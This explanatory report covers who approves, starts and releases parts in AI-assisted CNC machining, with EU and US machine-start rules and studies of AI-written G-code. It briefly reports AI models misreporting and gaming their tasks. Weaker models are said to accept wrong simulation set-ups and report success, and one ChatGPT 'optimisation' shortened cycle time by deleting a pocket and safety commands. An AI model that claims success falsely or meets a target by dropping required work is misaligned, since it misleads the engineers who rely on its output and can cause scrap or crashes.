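# Who decides and who answers in AI-assisted manufacturing: machine start, release and the legal manufacturer

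## How does an AI-assisted design become a finished part?

Manufacturers make many precise metal parts by cutting a block of metal to match a computer model. An engineer draws the part in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which stores its exact three-dimensional shape. A programmer turns that shape into a machine program, the list of moves, speeds and tool changes that a computer-controlled (CNC) milling machine follows, often written in a language named G-code. Someone then clamps a block in the machine and starts it, someone measures the result, and someone decides whether the company may sell it. AI tools (software based on machine learning that proposes or produces a design, a machine program or a production document) can now draft much of the early work. In the later steps, they mostly help with scheduling, inspection and paperwork.

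In a hypothetical example, company M sells a titanium bone plate in standard sizes under its own name. The plate is a flat strip with screw holes that a surgeon fixes across a fracture so that the bone can heal. M's engineer uses an AI tool from vendor V to design the plate and write the machine program. A separate machine shop, S, mills the plates, and an operator at S sets up, starts and watches the machine. M's quality manager then releases the finished plates, which means recording the decision that they may leave M's control.

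### From a request to a design

M first has to write down which bone the plate must fit, which loads it must carry and how long it must hold. AI tools can start from a much vaguer request. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, on turning such requests into mechanisms that work in simulation. The tasks covered 46 families of mechanism, and the agents did better when they got structured tests and a diagnosis of each failure.

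To design a part, engineers rely on finite-element simulation, in which software divides the part into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms under load. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. The CAD model had about 1,650 adjustable values, and Astra was limited to fifteen simulations of roughly two hours each. It lowered the chosen measure of strain by 32%, and the model calls cost $19. Tosca, an industrial program for optimising shapes, lowered the same measure by 10% from the same starting design. The team also tested an earlier Astra design, which was 25% better on that measure, in an independent and more detailed model of the stent's whole deployment. In that model, the strain was 14% lower than in the original design.

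People made the task solvable by choosing the strain measure, setting limits on the stent's inner width, its shortening and its metal, and writing the simulation set-up. One reason to leave the set-up to people, according to Starostina and colleagues, is that weaker models accept a wrong set-up and report success.

M's engineer is in the same position with the bone plate. An AI tool can make the plate lighter or stiffer under the forces that somebody typed in. If those forces describe a patient lying in bed, the plate may suit them very well but be unsuitable for a patient who walks. Somebody at M therefore has to decide whether the requirements are right and whether the evidence justifies making the plate.

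### From the design to a machine program

M now sends the design to S and asks for a price. AMT, a US trade association for manufacturing technology, describes software from the company Toolpath that works out within minutes whether a shop has the tools and capabilities to make a part. *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor* (Panchal, 2026) recommends letting agents collect the details of a request, find similar past jobs and draft the quote. A person should approve the price and any commitment to the customer.

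In computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software, the programmer picks the cutting operations and their order, the cutters, the speeds, and the sides from which to approach the block (*MillBill*, 2026). The software then generates toolpaths, the exact routes the cutter takes. A toolpath error of a fraction of a millimetre gouges the part or leaves metal behind. A narrow pocket can also be too deep for the cutter to reach the bottom, even when it is fully visible from above, because the holder that grips the cutter is wider than the cutter and hits the part first.

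In the MillBill system, a language model chooses the operations and cutters, and ordinary algorithms handle the geometry. In simulations of 100 test parts, its programs left 97.4% of the surface within 0.1 mm of the design. GPT-6 Astra, writing its own geometry code, reached 94.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 83.0%. The MillBill system scored 97.0% with a standard plan and no language model, so most of the accuracy came from the conventional software. A part can also score well and still be unusable. If the 2.6% of a bone plate's surface outside the 0.1 mm limit includes a screw hole, the plate may be scrap.

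Commercial tools follow a similar pattern, ending with a programmer's review. In Xometry's *Automating G Code for CNC Machines*, Jason Bowes of the British company CloudNC describes its product, CAM Assist. The user loads a 3D model, defines the set-ups (the positions in which the machine will hold the block) and presses a button. The software picks tools and drafts the program inside the shop's existing CAM package. The programmer then checks the draft and changes as much of it as they like. Bowes says the tool produces a workable strategy for around 80% of the parts in its class, and that one US customer cut programming time from 1.5–2 hours to 23 minutes, including fine-tuning. The vendor reported this customer's result, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

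Bowes acknowledges that the first version handed over a finished solution, so the programmer had to work through a complex operation to understand it and was editing rather than creating. The second version shows its reasoning as it works. Siemens, which sells an AI assistant for its own CAM software, also tells customers that a programmer still needs to validate what such assistants produce. The remaining decision at this step is whether to accept the program, and that decision belongs to someone who can read it.

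### Simulation, set-up and the trial run

Software can simulate the machining before anyone cuts metal. Unlike finite-element analysis, a machining simulation takes a model of the block, subtracts everything the cutter sweeps through, and compares what remains with the design. A digital twin also models the particular machine. Siemens's rule of thumb is "Always simulate before executing any NC code", where NC code is another name for a machine program. Modern Machine Shop, a trade magazine, reported in November 2025 that Novo Modo, a small shop with four machine tools, also wanted a sure way to test programs and prevent spindle crashes, in which the rotating head that holds the cutter hits something solid.

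A simulation covers only what somebody put into it. *MillBill* leaves out clamps, the limits of the machine's travel, and the bending, vibration and wear of the cutter. Six of its 100 test parts were longer than a typical machine can travel, and they received scores anyway. Lee (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, makes the general point: a program can be free of errors and match the design, and the cutter can still collide with something, because safety depends on the fixtures and stock in the machine that day. (A fixture is the device that holds the block, and the block is the stock.)

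The operator handles that day's fixtures and stock. At S, this means clamping the titanium, loading the cutters in the numbered positions the program specifies, and telling the machine exactly where the block sits. AI tools can prepare the paperwork for this. *The Future of Machining* (Brooks, 2026) describes, partly as a forecast, agents that turn a part design into a package of set-up sheets, tool lists and program checks for human review. *From On-Control Programming to Collision-Free Machining* (Johann, 2026) covers software for automating the clamping set-up and detecting collisions at the machine. Someone still has to check that the real machine matches the set-up sheet. Modern Machine Shop's *10 Patterns Shaping Machine Shops Right Now* notes that tools must be in the positions recorded in the system.

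The next step is a trial run. Shops commonly run the first piece slowly, with a hand near the stop button, and measure it before making a second. The operator decides whether to carry on, adjust or stop. Some software now corrects the cut while it is under way. *The Evolving Role of Machinists in Autonomous Manufacturing Environments* (Brooks, 2026) links this development to a change in the machinist's job, from writing programs towards overseeing AI-written ones.

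### Production, inspection and release

Once the first plate measures correctly, S makes the batch. The remaining decisions are more routine, such as which job goes first and when to change a worn cutter. Panchal would let agents suggest schedule changes while the person who runs the floor approves the priorities. Reata Engineering & Machine Works already does something like this. According to IMTS, a manufacturing trade show that publishes accounts from shops, Reata uses AI to suggest the order of jobs at its saws and to write a daily summary of what to ship. Its agent for contacting suppliers was still in development at the time.

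Inspectors compare the plates with the drawing. They may use a gauge that either fits a hole or does not, or a measuring machine that records points on the surface and compares them with the CAD model. AI can do some of the visual inspection. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in U.S. Manufacturing*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes cameras and algorithms that find defects a human eye might miss. AI can also fill in quality reports and flag trends, such as a hole that grows slightly with each plate. Panchal limits AI to these tasks and leaves qualified staff to accept parts, sign off, and decide what to do with a part that fails. That last decision is harder than it sounds because the options usually include reworking the part as well as scrapping it.

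Finally, M's quality manager reviews the measurements, material certificates and any deviations, then releases or refuses the batch.

### How much of this is ordinary practice?

Manufacturers use AI less than the research suggests. *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026) reports the software firm Digit's analysis of Census Bureau survey data. The share of US manufacturers using AI in any business function rose from 1.8% in September 2023 to 13.9% in February 2026, although the article also gives the current figure as 12.6%. NIST cites a much higher figure, 46%, from an industry group's survey that counts tools such as chatbots. Most of the gap is probably due to differences in who answered and what counted as use. *Smart Manufacturing Adoption Study 2025* (Soileau and Harris, 2025) had only 117 responses but is consistent with the lower figures. It found that AI adoption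 was growing faster than that of any other technology in the survey and that most manufacturers were at an early stage.

The kind of use matters more for the bone plate. In the figures NIST collects, 39% of manufacturers deploy AI in production, 24% in quality operations and 11% in product design. Modern Machine Shop found that shops were curious but cautious, and that the most credible uses were narrow ones such as recruiting, analysis and front-office support. A company like M, which uses one AI tool for both the design and the machine program, is therefore ahead of common practice. However, CloudNC counts over 1,000 shops using CAM Assist, which suggests that at least using AI to write the machine program is no longer unusual.

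### Three decisions that people run together

Approving a design, starting a machine and releasing finished goods are easy to confuse, partly because companies "release" both drawings to production and batches to customers. Bowes's account of CAM Assist ends with the programmer checking the code and pressing start, and treats the two as one step. They may be one step in a small shop, where the same person does both, but in the bone plate example the program comes from M and the machine is started at S.

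Approving the design commits M to a shape, a material and a set of tolerances (the permitted deviations from the drawing). M can do this at a desk, weeks before anyone cuts titanium, and can later withdraw the approval. Starting the machine is a decision about one machine at one moment, with a particular block in the clamp and perhaps a colleague's hand near the cutter, and it can't be undone even a second later. Releasing the plates is a decision about objects that already exist and the records that came with them.

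A correct answer to one of these questions says little about the others. In *Impact of AI-assisted Computer-Aided Manufacturing Interfaces on Engineering Students' CNC Programming Skills*, Lesser and Ghazinejad (2026) ran a course in which some students used CAM Assist and others programmed by hand. A staff member checked each program for safety before the student could mill the part, and the class later measured the parts against tolerances. Many parts missed some of the tolerances even though their programs had passed the safety check. The students had not seen the exact criteria beforehand, so the results are not a fair measure of their skill, but they do show that a program can be safe to run and still produce an unacceptable part.

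The opposite failure, a design that is too weak, is worse for M. S can mill the plates safely and exactly as drawn, and every plate will pass inspection because the inspector measures against the drawing. If an AI tool drafts the inspection plan from the same drawing, the plan will contain the same mistake.

### Authority, responsibility and liability

Authority is the power to say yes or no, and responsibility is the duty to do a piece of work properly. In the example, different people hold them.

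| Decision | Who may say yes or no | Who must do the work behind it properly |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the design | The person M names to approve designs | M's engineer, who sets the loads and checks what V's tool produced |
| Start the machine | The operator at S | M's engineer for the program; the operator for the clamping, the cutters and the guards |
| Release the plates | M's quality manager | The inspectors who measure the plates and the staff who keep the records |

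Laws and contracts place liability, the duty to pay when something goes wrong, mostly on companies, and sometimes on a company whose own staff made no mistake. A patient whose plate snaps may have a claim against M, because the plate carries M's name, even if the error happened at S. M may then try to recover the money from S or V, depending on their contracts.

A company can arrange all this badly even without AI. A quality manager may have the authority to refuse a batch but no time to look at it, or an operator may be responsible for a safe start but have no power to reject a program that looks wrong. AI drafting adds another case, in which M's engineer is responsible for a machine program that nobody at M wrote and that the engineer may not fully understand. AMT (2026) takes the trade's usual position that AI can draft but accountability cannot be separated from the work. For M, that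 means making sure the engineer has enough time and skill to reject the draft.

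## Why should a person control machine start?

A machine program contains almost nothing about the state of the machine on the day it runs. The program for M's bone plate makes S's mill fetch the cutter in position 4 and bring its tip to 2 mm above the titanium block. The mill makes those moves even if position 4 holds the wrong cutter, the block has shifted in its clamp, or a colleague is still reaching in for a dropped spanner.

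A person at the machine should control its start because they can check the conditions just before it runs. The clamp, the cutter, the position settings and where people have their hands can all change after the programmer has finished, often only minutes before the start, so neither the programmer nor an AI tool that wrote the program could have checked them. The person has to check before starting the machine, because nobody can undo a start, and the check is useful only if that person is free to refuse.

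This argument depends on a person being the best available means of finding out what is in the machine. For some facts that is no longer true, because a sensor is more reliable. People don't have to be especially good at checking for the argument to hold, and their attention is limited. Some programs written by AI tools contain errors, but the argument would apply even if none did, because a flawless programmer in another building would not know what is in the machine either.

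### Starting a milling machine

Suppose an operator measures one cutter but loads another, so the length recorded in the control for cutter 4 is 20 mm too short. The control uses that length to calculate the tip's position. When the program calls for a stop 2 mm above the block, the tip will go to 18 mm below the surface. Every line of the program is correct, and a simulation with the right cutter would have shown no problem. At 30 metres a minute, an ordinary speed for a modern mill moving between cuts, the last 20 mm take 0.04 seconds. An operator who presses start and watches cannot reach the stop button in time to prevent the crash.

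The usual start procedure deals with this by slowing everything down. Details vary between makes of machine, but the operator normally selects a mode first, which should not move anything. In manual mode, the operator moves the machine with buttons or a handwheel, for example to find the edge of the block. In automatic mode, the control runs a stored program.

The operator then closes the door. An interlock, a device that keeps the machine from running unless a condition is met, blocks the start until the door is shut. Many mills also lock the door until the cutter has stopped turning. The operator next resets the machine, which clears alarms and normally returns the program to its first line. Starting from the middle is risky because the skipped lines may select the cutter, its speed or the reference point.

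Cycle start, usually a green button, starts the program. Before running a first piece, the operator normally switches on single-step running, in which the control runs one line of the program and then waits for another press. The operator also turns down the speed. At 5% of full speed, moving the same 20 mm takes 0.8 seconds.

Feed hold is the most useful control here. It pauses the cutter's travel but usually leaves it spinning. If the operator presses it on the way down, the screen shows how far the cutter still has to go. In the example, the screen might show 50 mm of travel left when the tip is only 32 mm above the block, so the operator can see that something is wrong without having to react quickly.

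The checks continue after the first cut. According to Modern Machine Shop's *4 Ways to Stop a Cycle to Allow Operator Intervention*, most programmers put an optional stop, written M01, after each cutting tool. The machine stops there only when a switch on the panel is on. The person setting up can then inspect what each tool has done to the first workpiece before the next tool starts.

Pressing the green button is a small part of how a person starts a machine. Most of the protection comes from the slow approach and the comparisons the person makes along the way. An AI agent that only sends the start command replaces the button press but omits the slow approach and the comparisons.

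### The European rule on starting

The main European text is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. A few parts, such as the rules for the bodies that assess machinery, already apply.

The regulation governs how manufacturers design and build machinery. It leaves the protection of workers who use the machines largely to other rules, including national ones. A mill can therefore meet all of the regulation's requirements on starting even if an operator at S presses the start button without looking.

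Under section 1.2.3 of the safety requirements in Annex III, a machine may start "only by voluntary actuation of a control device provided for the purpose". The same applies to a restart after a stoppage, whatever the cause, and to a significant change in operating conditions. If a power cut stops S's mill, it must not resume cutting when the power returns. Someone may restart the machine or change its operating conditions with a device other than the start control, but they must operate that device voluntarily and it must not create a hazard.

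Section 1.2.2 requires that, where there is a hazard, a control takes effect only through a deliberate action, so a start button needs a collar or some other protection against being pressed by accident. The manufacturer must also either enable the operator to make sure from every control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or design the control system to prevent a start while somebody is there. The manufacturer may rely on a warning sound or light only if neither is possible, and the warning must give people time to leave the danger zone or prevent the start.

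Stopping a machine is much less restricted than starting it. Under section 1.2.4, the stop control takes priority over the start controls. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine and may only make a restart possible. If a machine has several control positions, using one must disable the others except for their stop controls, so in effect one person at a time can start the machine, but anyone at a control position can stop it.

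This asymmetry helps a shop decide what to delegate to software. If an AI tool monitoring the cut stops it without good reason, S usually loses some time and perhaps a plate, but if the tool starts the mill without good reason, someone may lose a finger. A shop can reasonably let software stop a machine long before it considers letting software start one.

#### The exception for automatic mode

Section 1.2.3 also makes a large exception for machines in automatic mode, which may start, restart or change their operating conditions without anyone intervening, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The obvious use is a mill with a pallet changer, which swaps a finished part for a fresh block. Once someone has started the batch, the mill can begin each new part itself.

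The exception appears to cover a first start as well as these repeats, because the text lists starting separately from restarting. It could also be read as covering only the repeats. Article 3 of the regulation defines 38 terms, but not "automatic mode" or "voluntary actuation". The most natural reading is that European law requires either a deliberate start or a machine designed so that starting without one creates no hazard, which means a human start is not always required.

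That second option is demanding for a milling machine because the manufacturer would have to consider every way an automatic start could hurt someone, including through reasonably foreseeable human errors. A fully enclosed mill with a locked door and an automatic loader might pass, but an open machine on which operators change clamps by hand almost certainly would not.

#### Limits on self-evolving control systems

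Section 1.2.1 adds limits for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy, such as a system that keeps learning in the factory. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for one year.

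For every control system, whether or not it learns, the manufacturer sets the bounds of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor an operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A learning system on S's mill could therefore adjust the cutting speed within safe bounds, but it could not learn to ignore the door interlock to speed up production.

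These limits may not apply to the AI agents that people now connect to machines. A language model that stays fixed after training is not obviously self-evolving, and an agent on a computer elsewhere may not count as part of the mill's control system. More general duties still provide some protection. No machine may start unexpectedly, and under section 1.1.9 the manufacturer must design the machine so that connecting another device, or communicating with a remote one, does not lead to a hazardous situation. An agent that communicates with the mill is such a remote device, whatever kind of model it uses.

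### The American rule on locking machines off

In US law, the most important rule here concerns who can stop a machine from being started. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (29 CFR 1910.147), a standard from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, requires workers to cut a machine off from its energy source before working on it if it could start unexpectedly and injure them. In a lockout, each worker normally puts a personal lock on the switch that disconnects the power, and the machine cannot run until every lock is removed.

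The rule covers servicing and maintenance, which by definition include setting up, but not normal production. OSHA (2006) confirmed that it applies to changing a drill bit or setting up any machine tool, unless the work meets one of the exceptions. The main exception covers minor tool changes and adjustments during normal production, if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production and the employer protects the worker in some other way. Replacing a worn cutter halfway through a batch of plates could qualify, but fitting a new clamp for a part that S has never made looks much more like setting up.

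Where the exception applies, OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout* lists acceptable alternatives, including interlocked guards, a disconnect switch close to the machine, and control switches that only the worker doing the job can operate. Exclusive control is the important feature, because a switch within the operator's reach gives little protection if someone in the office can start the mill from a computer.

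Under the lockout rule, push buttons and selector switches do not count as devices that isolate energy, because they only send a signal to the control and leave the power connected. OSHA's 2006 letter, which dealt mainly with presses, said that relying on control circuits alone is not enough because the control may malfunction or somebody else may activate the machine. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If S's operator leaves the mill in manual mode and reaches inside, the operator is relying on the control, the network and every program with access to them not to override that mode. An agent's command cannot start the mill if the operator has locked the power off.

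The European Union's regulation has a corresponding design requirement that machines must have a means of disconnecting them from every energy source. People must be able to lock it if reconnection could endanger someone. Under both systems, a worker inside a machine therefore doesn't have to rely on a promise that nobody will start it.

### Presses that start themselves

The United States also has a rule that lets a sensor start a dangerous machine. This rule is the closest thing to a real test of the argument that a person should control machine start.

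A mechanical power press brings down a heavy part, the ram, to punch or shape a sheet of metal. Workers often load each sheet by hand. Many presses have a light curtain, a row of light beams in front of the opening, and the press stops if a hand breaks the beams. A press with presence-sensing device initiation (PSDI) also uses the curtain to start. The worker puts in a sheet and pulls their hands out, and the ram comes down once the beams are clear.

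According to OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses Update* (2021), the original rule of 1971 required an operator to start each stroke with a hand control or a pedal. In 1976 OSHA allowed one company, Interlake Stamping of Ohio, to try letting a sensor start the stroke, partly because this reduced fatigue, a recognised cause of accidents. After five years the company found that productivity had risen by 30%. It reported no injuries to workers using the system in 26 years. OSHA opened the option to other companies in 1988, in paragraph (h) of 29 CFR 1910.217.

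#### What the rule requires

The conditions in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, keep a person in charge of starting the run. The operator must select the sensor mode and then arm it with a separate, overt action. If no stroke follows within a set time of at most 30 seconds, the mode switches off and the operator must arm it again. The same happens after someone presses stop or opens an interlocked guard. Each start signal may produce only one stroke. Workers may not use the mode while fitting or adjusting the dies, the shaped tools that form the metal. The rule also excludes any press that a person could enter by passing completely through the light curtain, because its beams would then be clear with the person inside.

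The curtain has to be far enough away for the press to stop before a hand arrives. The rule gives a formula for the minimum distance:

Ds = Hs × (Ts + Tp + Tr + 2Tm) + Dp

Hs is the assumed speed of a hand, 1.6 metres per second. Ts is the time the press takes to stop, Tp is the sensor's response time, and Tr is the response time of the controls between the sensor and the press. Tm allows for brake wear and is counted twice. Dp allows for how far fingers can get through the beams before the sensor detects them. For a press that stops in 0.20 seconds, with 0.05 seconds for the sensor and controls together and 0.02 seconds for brake wear, the sum in brackets is 0.29 seconds. The curtain must then be at least 46.4 cm from the dies, plus Dp.

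The system must also be built so that one failure or one operator mistake does not injure anyone at the dies. Engineers can test a press against this requirement by measuring its stopping time and disconnecting a sensor to see what happens.

#### Whether anyone used it

Almost nobody used these systems. The 1988 rule required an outside organisation, approved by OSHA, to validate each system when it was installed and at least once a year afterwards. By 2021 no organisation had applied for that approval. Interlake had kept using its system under its original permission, and in 2011 it asked for a permanent exemption from outside validation. OSHA attached further conditions, and Interlake withdrew the request because of the cost. It removed the system in 2013, and in 2021 OSHA knew of no remaining user.

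The rule remains in force. OSHA (2025) proposed to renew its paperwork requirements, assuming ten respondents, which is probably a placeholder rather than a count of actual users. EHS Today's *Machine Safeguarding* attributes the absence of sensor starts in US factories to the validation requirement and mentions a history of safe use in Canada and Europe. Nothing in this record suggests that companies gave up sensor starts because of injuries.

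Interlake's clean record is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds. Between 2007 and 2015, OSHA received an average of only 23 reports of press accidents a year nationwide, and it believes employers under-report them. A single company could easily go decades without an injury whichever way it started its presses. The record shows that a sensor can start a press safely under careful management, but it can't show that a sensor is safer than a pedal.

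It does rule out the strongest version of the argument for human start, in which a person must begin every movement. On a press that repeats the same stroke with the same dies, mostly just the position of the worker's hands changes between strokes, and a light curtain detects that very well. The things it cannot detect, such as badly fitted dies, change only when someone sets up the press, and the US rule prohibits sensor starts during setup.

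### Machining with nobody there

Milling shops came to a similar arrangement for different reasons. Modern Machine Shop's ideal is fully automatic running, in which someone starts the cycle and the machine completes the whole program without stopping, so that the operator can do other work. Each planned stop adds time to every part, and the magazine recommends stopping for an operator only when no automatic alternative is left. Some shops even leave machines running overnight with the lights off.

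Running an enclosed mill unattended can be quite safe because nobody is near enough to be injured. The operator has already checked the clamp, the cutters and the position settings on the first piece, and the later pieces repeat those conditions. The main risk is damage to the machine and the workpiece. For example, a cutter can break overnight and leave material that the next cutter hits, and the operator finds a damaged spindle in the morning.

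There are exceptions. Fine titanium chips can burn, so a night run of M's plates carries a fire risk that a run of steel parts would not. Under the European Union's regulation, an unsupervised machine needs a suitable sound or light signal if a fault could endanger people, but in an empty building the signal is of little use unless it reaches someone who can act on it. The danger to people also returns as soon as somebody comes back, because an operator who opens the door at six in the morning to clear chips changes the conditions the automatic run depended on.

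A person should still control the first start after anyone has changed the set-up or been within reach of the moving parts. Between those events, the machine can start its own cycles as long as interlocks cover what might change. For S, that means one careful human start for a new batch of plates, followed by perhaps forty automatic ones, and another human start whenever somebody has opened the door to work inside.

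### AI agents that start 3D printers

AI agents already start real machines, although mostly small ones. *AI Agent 3D Printing Project Shows Automated Printer Control* (Stevenson, 2026), an article on the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, describes a project by João Silva, who published a set of instructions, called a skill, that lets an AI agent operate a Flashforge AD5X printer. The agent converts a 3D model into a machine program, corrects known problems in the code, uploads it over the network and starts the print. An owner who is out can message the agent for three more copies of a sculpture, and the agent will start the job.

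Kiln, software that connects AI agents to printers, works in a similar way. Kiln's *First real prints* describes how one user sent a text message, the agent transferred the file, started the printer and monitored the job, and the user later walked over to collect a finished coaster. Another user's agent sent webcam photographs every half hour. Kiln's developers list checks before each print, validation of the machine program and temperature limits. They list authentication, which establishes who is giving the command, as optional.

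A desktop printer is much less dangerous than a mill. Its motors are weak, and the likely injuries are burns and pinched fingers, though fire is the serious risk. But the agent lacks the same kind of information as it does with a mill. The most common problem is that the last print is still on the bed, the plate on which the printer builds parts, and a new job will run into it. The owner who asked for three more sculptures may not have known whether the bed was empty.

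At Duke University's Co-Lab, a student workshop, the networked 3D printers will not take a new job until staff have cleared the bed, and pressing reset does not get round this (*3D printers update bed clearing*). Students can still send jobs from anywhere, but the network can't detect whether the bed is clear, so a person at the printer has to confirm it.

Print farms, which run many printers at once, automate that step. 3DQue sells software with remote start and stop and detection of failed prints, and *AutoPrint3D brings more automation to 3D printer farms* reports that a newer version adds automatic removal of finished parts. 3D Printing Industry calls the wider aim "lights-out" printing, with very little human oversight. These businesses have replaced the human check with equipment that an owner who connects an agent to an ordinary home printer usually doesn't have.

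### Does an agent's command count as a deliberate start?

The European rule applies to many 3D printers as well as to mills, because the European Union's regulation excludes ordinary office machinery but specifically includes 3D printers. For both kinds of machine, whether a start counts as "voluntary actuation" depends on what the person did.

Suppose an agent tells S's operator that the program for the plates is ready. The operator walks to the mill, checks the clamp and presses cycle start. This clearly satisfies the rule, because the agent did not start anything.

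Suppose the operator is at home and taps "start" on a phone, and the agent passes the command to the mill. The tap is deliberate, so it satisfies the words about voluntary actuation. The phone app may also count as a device provided for the purpose if the mill's manufacturer designed it as a start control. But the operator can't see the machine, so the start misses most of what those words are meant to achieve. Unless a camera or something similar lets the operator make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, the mill itself has to prevent a start while someone is there.

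The hardest case is an instruction given in advance. Suppose the operator tells the agent in the morning to run the plates whenever the mill is free, and the agent sends the start command at 3:40 in the afternoon. The text does not settle whether the operator started the machine. The better reading is that this is an automatic start, because nobody operated a start control at 3:40. It is then permissible only if the mill is in automatic mode and the start creates no hazard. The operator's morning decision could be treated as the deliberate act, but the same argument would apply to a timer, which will start a machine even while someone is reaching into it. A manufacturer that wants to allow such starts would be wise to design for the stricter reading.

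A command that arrives over a network is also poor evidence that anyone intended it. Stevenson (2026), in *AI Hacking Has Arrived In The 3D Printing Industry*, reported that the security researcher Yannick Dixken spent a week examining a Prusa printer with the help of Anthropic's Claude and found about 23 defects. One of them let an attacker take over the printer's main controller through the network. The attack was not trivial, because it first required control of a service the printer used or interception of its traffic. Even so, any rule that treats a network command as proof of a person's decision would have failed against it.

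### When an interlock protects better than a person

An operator who presses cycle start two hundred times a week will not look equally carefully each time. A door switch works the same way all week and acts much faster than a person can. Where a simple device can detect the dangerous condition directly, the operator should not be able to override it.

The European Union's regulation takes this approach to movable guards. An interlocked guard must prevent hazardous movement until it is closed, and opening it must trigger a stop. If an operator could reach the danger zone before the parts stop moving, the guard must also stay locked until the risk has passed. If part of the guard fails or is missing, the machine must not start, or must stop if it is already running. Guards and protective devices must be hard to bypass, since operators under time pressure sometimes defeat them.

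For the start of S's mill, the checks divide roughly as follows.

| What must be true | Best check |
|---|---|
| The door is closed | An interlock |
| Nobody is inside a machine large enough to enter | A personal lock on the power switch, held by each person who goes in |
| The cutter has the recorded length | A sensor that measures it in the machine, or the slow first approach |
| The block is in the recorded position | A touch probe, a sensor that finds the block's surfaces |
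| The clamp will hold the block during the cut | The operator |
| The program is the version that M approved | Software that compares the two files |
| The set-up as a whole makes sense for this part | The operator |

People are the best check in only two of the seven rows, which are also the two hardest to automate. A pressure sensor can confirm that a hydraulic clamp is pushing, but it won't detect that the clamp is gripping a burr, a rough edge that will give way under load. An operator who has clamped a few thousand blocks may well notice the burr, or at least sense that something is off and run the first cut more slowly.

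Better sensors and AI vision will probably move more of these checks away from the operator. A camera system could one day judge a clamp better than a tired person does. Before such a system controls the start of a mill, it should have to meet the standard US law sets for sensor-started presses, under which no single failure or mistake injures anyone. A photograph every half hour falls far short of that standard. Engineers know how to demonstrate compliance for a light curtain and a brake, but this is much harder for a language model that interprets a picture, because its mistakes do not come from a short list of parts that can break.

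In the meantime, S can use AI agents for most of the work around the start. An agent can load the approved program, compare the tool list with the cutters in the machine, flag a missing measurement and queue the job. S should configure the mill to block network starts in manual mode and after anyone has opened the door to work inside, until the operator has checked the machine and reset it at the panel. The operator also needs permission to delay a job. If S schedules jobs as though each will start on time, the operator will be under pressure to press the button even when the clamp looks wrong.

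## What do AI-written machine programs get wrong?

Some AI-written machine programs contain errors, and a mill will carry out the worst errors without raising an alarm.

### A faster program that left out a pocket

For *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (2026), published in the journal Machines, two researchers at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca in Romania asked ChatGPT to improve a working program for milling a small aluminium car part. The program came from SolidCam, a commercial CAM package. They supplied the drawing and the program, asked for a better finish and a shorter cycle time, and set no other limits. They then cut three parts with each version on the same Haas milling machine, with the same clamping.

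The cycle time fell from 2 minutes 39 seconds to 1 minute 45 seconds, a saving of 54 seconds out of 159, or 34%, although the paper gives 37%. The average surface roughness also fell, from 0.68 to 0.11 micrometres, but the original surface was already well within the 3.2 that the drawing allowed.

All three new parts were scrap. ChatGPT had deleted the commands that milled a pocket (a recess in the part). The researchers also noted four added holes. Omitting the pocket accounts for 45 of the 54 seconds saved. The other operations together took 9 seconds less than before, or about 8%.

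ChatGPT had also removed two kinds of safety command, G43 and G28. G43 makes the control allow for the length of the cutter. Without it, the cutter goes too deep by its whole length. G28 sends the machine back to a safe position, for example before a tool change. The researchers put G43 back before they cut anything, so nobody ran the program as ChatGPT wrote it.

The paper suggests three reasons for the missing pocket. Training may favour short answers, and the pocket took up 31% of the code. The model may be unable to infer what shape the commands produce. Or its training examples may mostly show optimisation as deletion. All three would produce the same result, so the trial can't distinguish between them. The three parts were made from one program, so they reflect a single AI answer and can't show how often ChatGPT makes this mistake. The request did not include the requirement that the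 part keep its shape, which a programmer would assume, and the researchers did not test whether including it would have preserved the pocket.

The smoother surface is also puzzling. ChatGPT raised the speed at which the cutter advances by 20–50% but the spindle speed by only 8–17%, so the cutter advanced further with each turn, which normally leaves a rougher surface.

### Older and newer models

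The ChatGPT version in that trial dates from late 2024 or early 2025, and models have improved quickly at this task. *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining* (Šket, Potočnik and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both since superseded. The part was a 150 mm cube with five holes and a top face to mill flat. The team checked the programs in Siemens's CAM software but did not cut any metal. GPT-3.5's best program ran the cutter into the workpiece, followed an arc in the wrong direction and missed parts of the face. GPT-4o's program produced the right shape.

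The team also planted three errors in a good program. They removed M3 (the command that starts the spindle), replaced a cutting move with a rapid one, and changed a spindle speed from 7,160 turns a minute to 716,000. GPT-3.5 reported no errors, while GPT-4o found all three.

A cube with five holes is one of the simplest parts to mill. The 100 parts in *MillBill* are a better test of 2026 models because 90 of them need more than one set-up. GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.3% of the surface within 0.1 mm, but its scores ranged from 1.1% on one part to 100% on several. Without the lowest-scoring part, its average would be about 95.3%.

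Most of Astra's errors were large. Errors exceeded 0.1 mm on 5.7% of the surface, and about three quarters of that area (4.4% of the surface) was off by more than 0.5 mm. This suggests blunders such as a cut in the wrong place, which is fairly good news for M, because a simulation shows a blunder much more clearly than a slight inaccuracy.

Weaker models still fail badly. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model that a company can run on its own hardware, scored 7.9% when it wrote its own geometry code. The uncut blocks would have scored 10.6%, so on average its programs were worse than no machining. The same model scored 97.4% inside the MillBill system, where conventional software calculates every movement. How an AI tool divides the work between the model and conventional software may therefore matter more to a shop than which model the tool contains.

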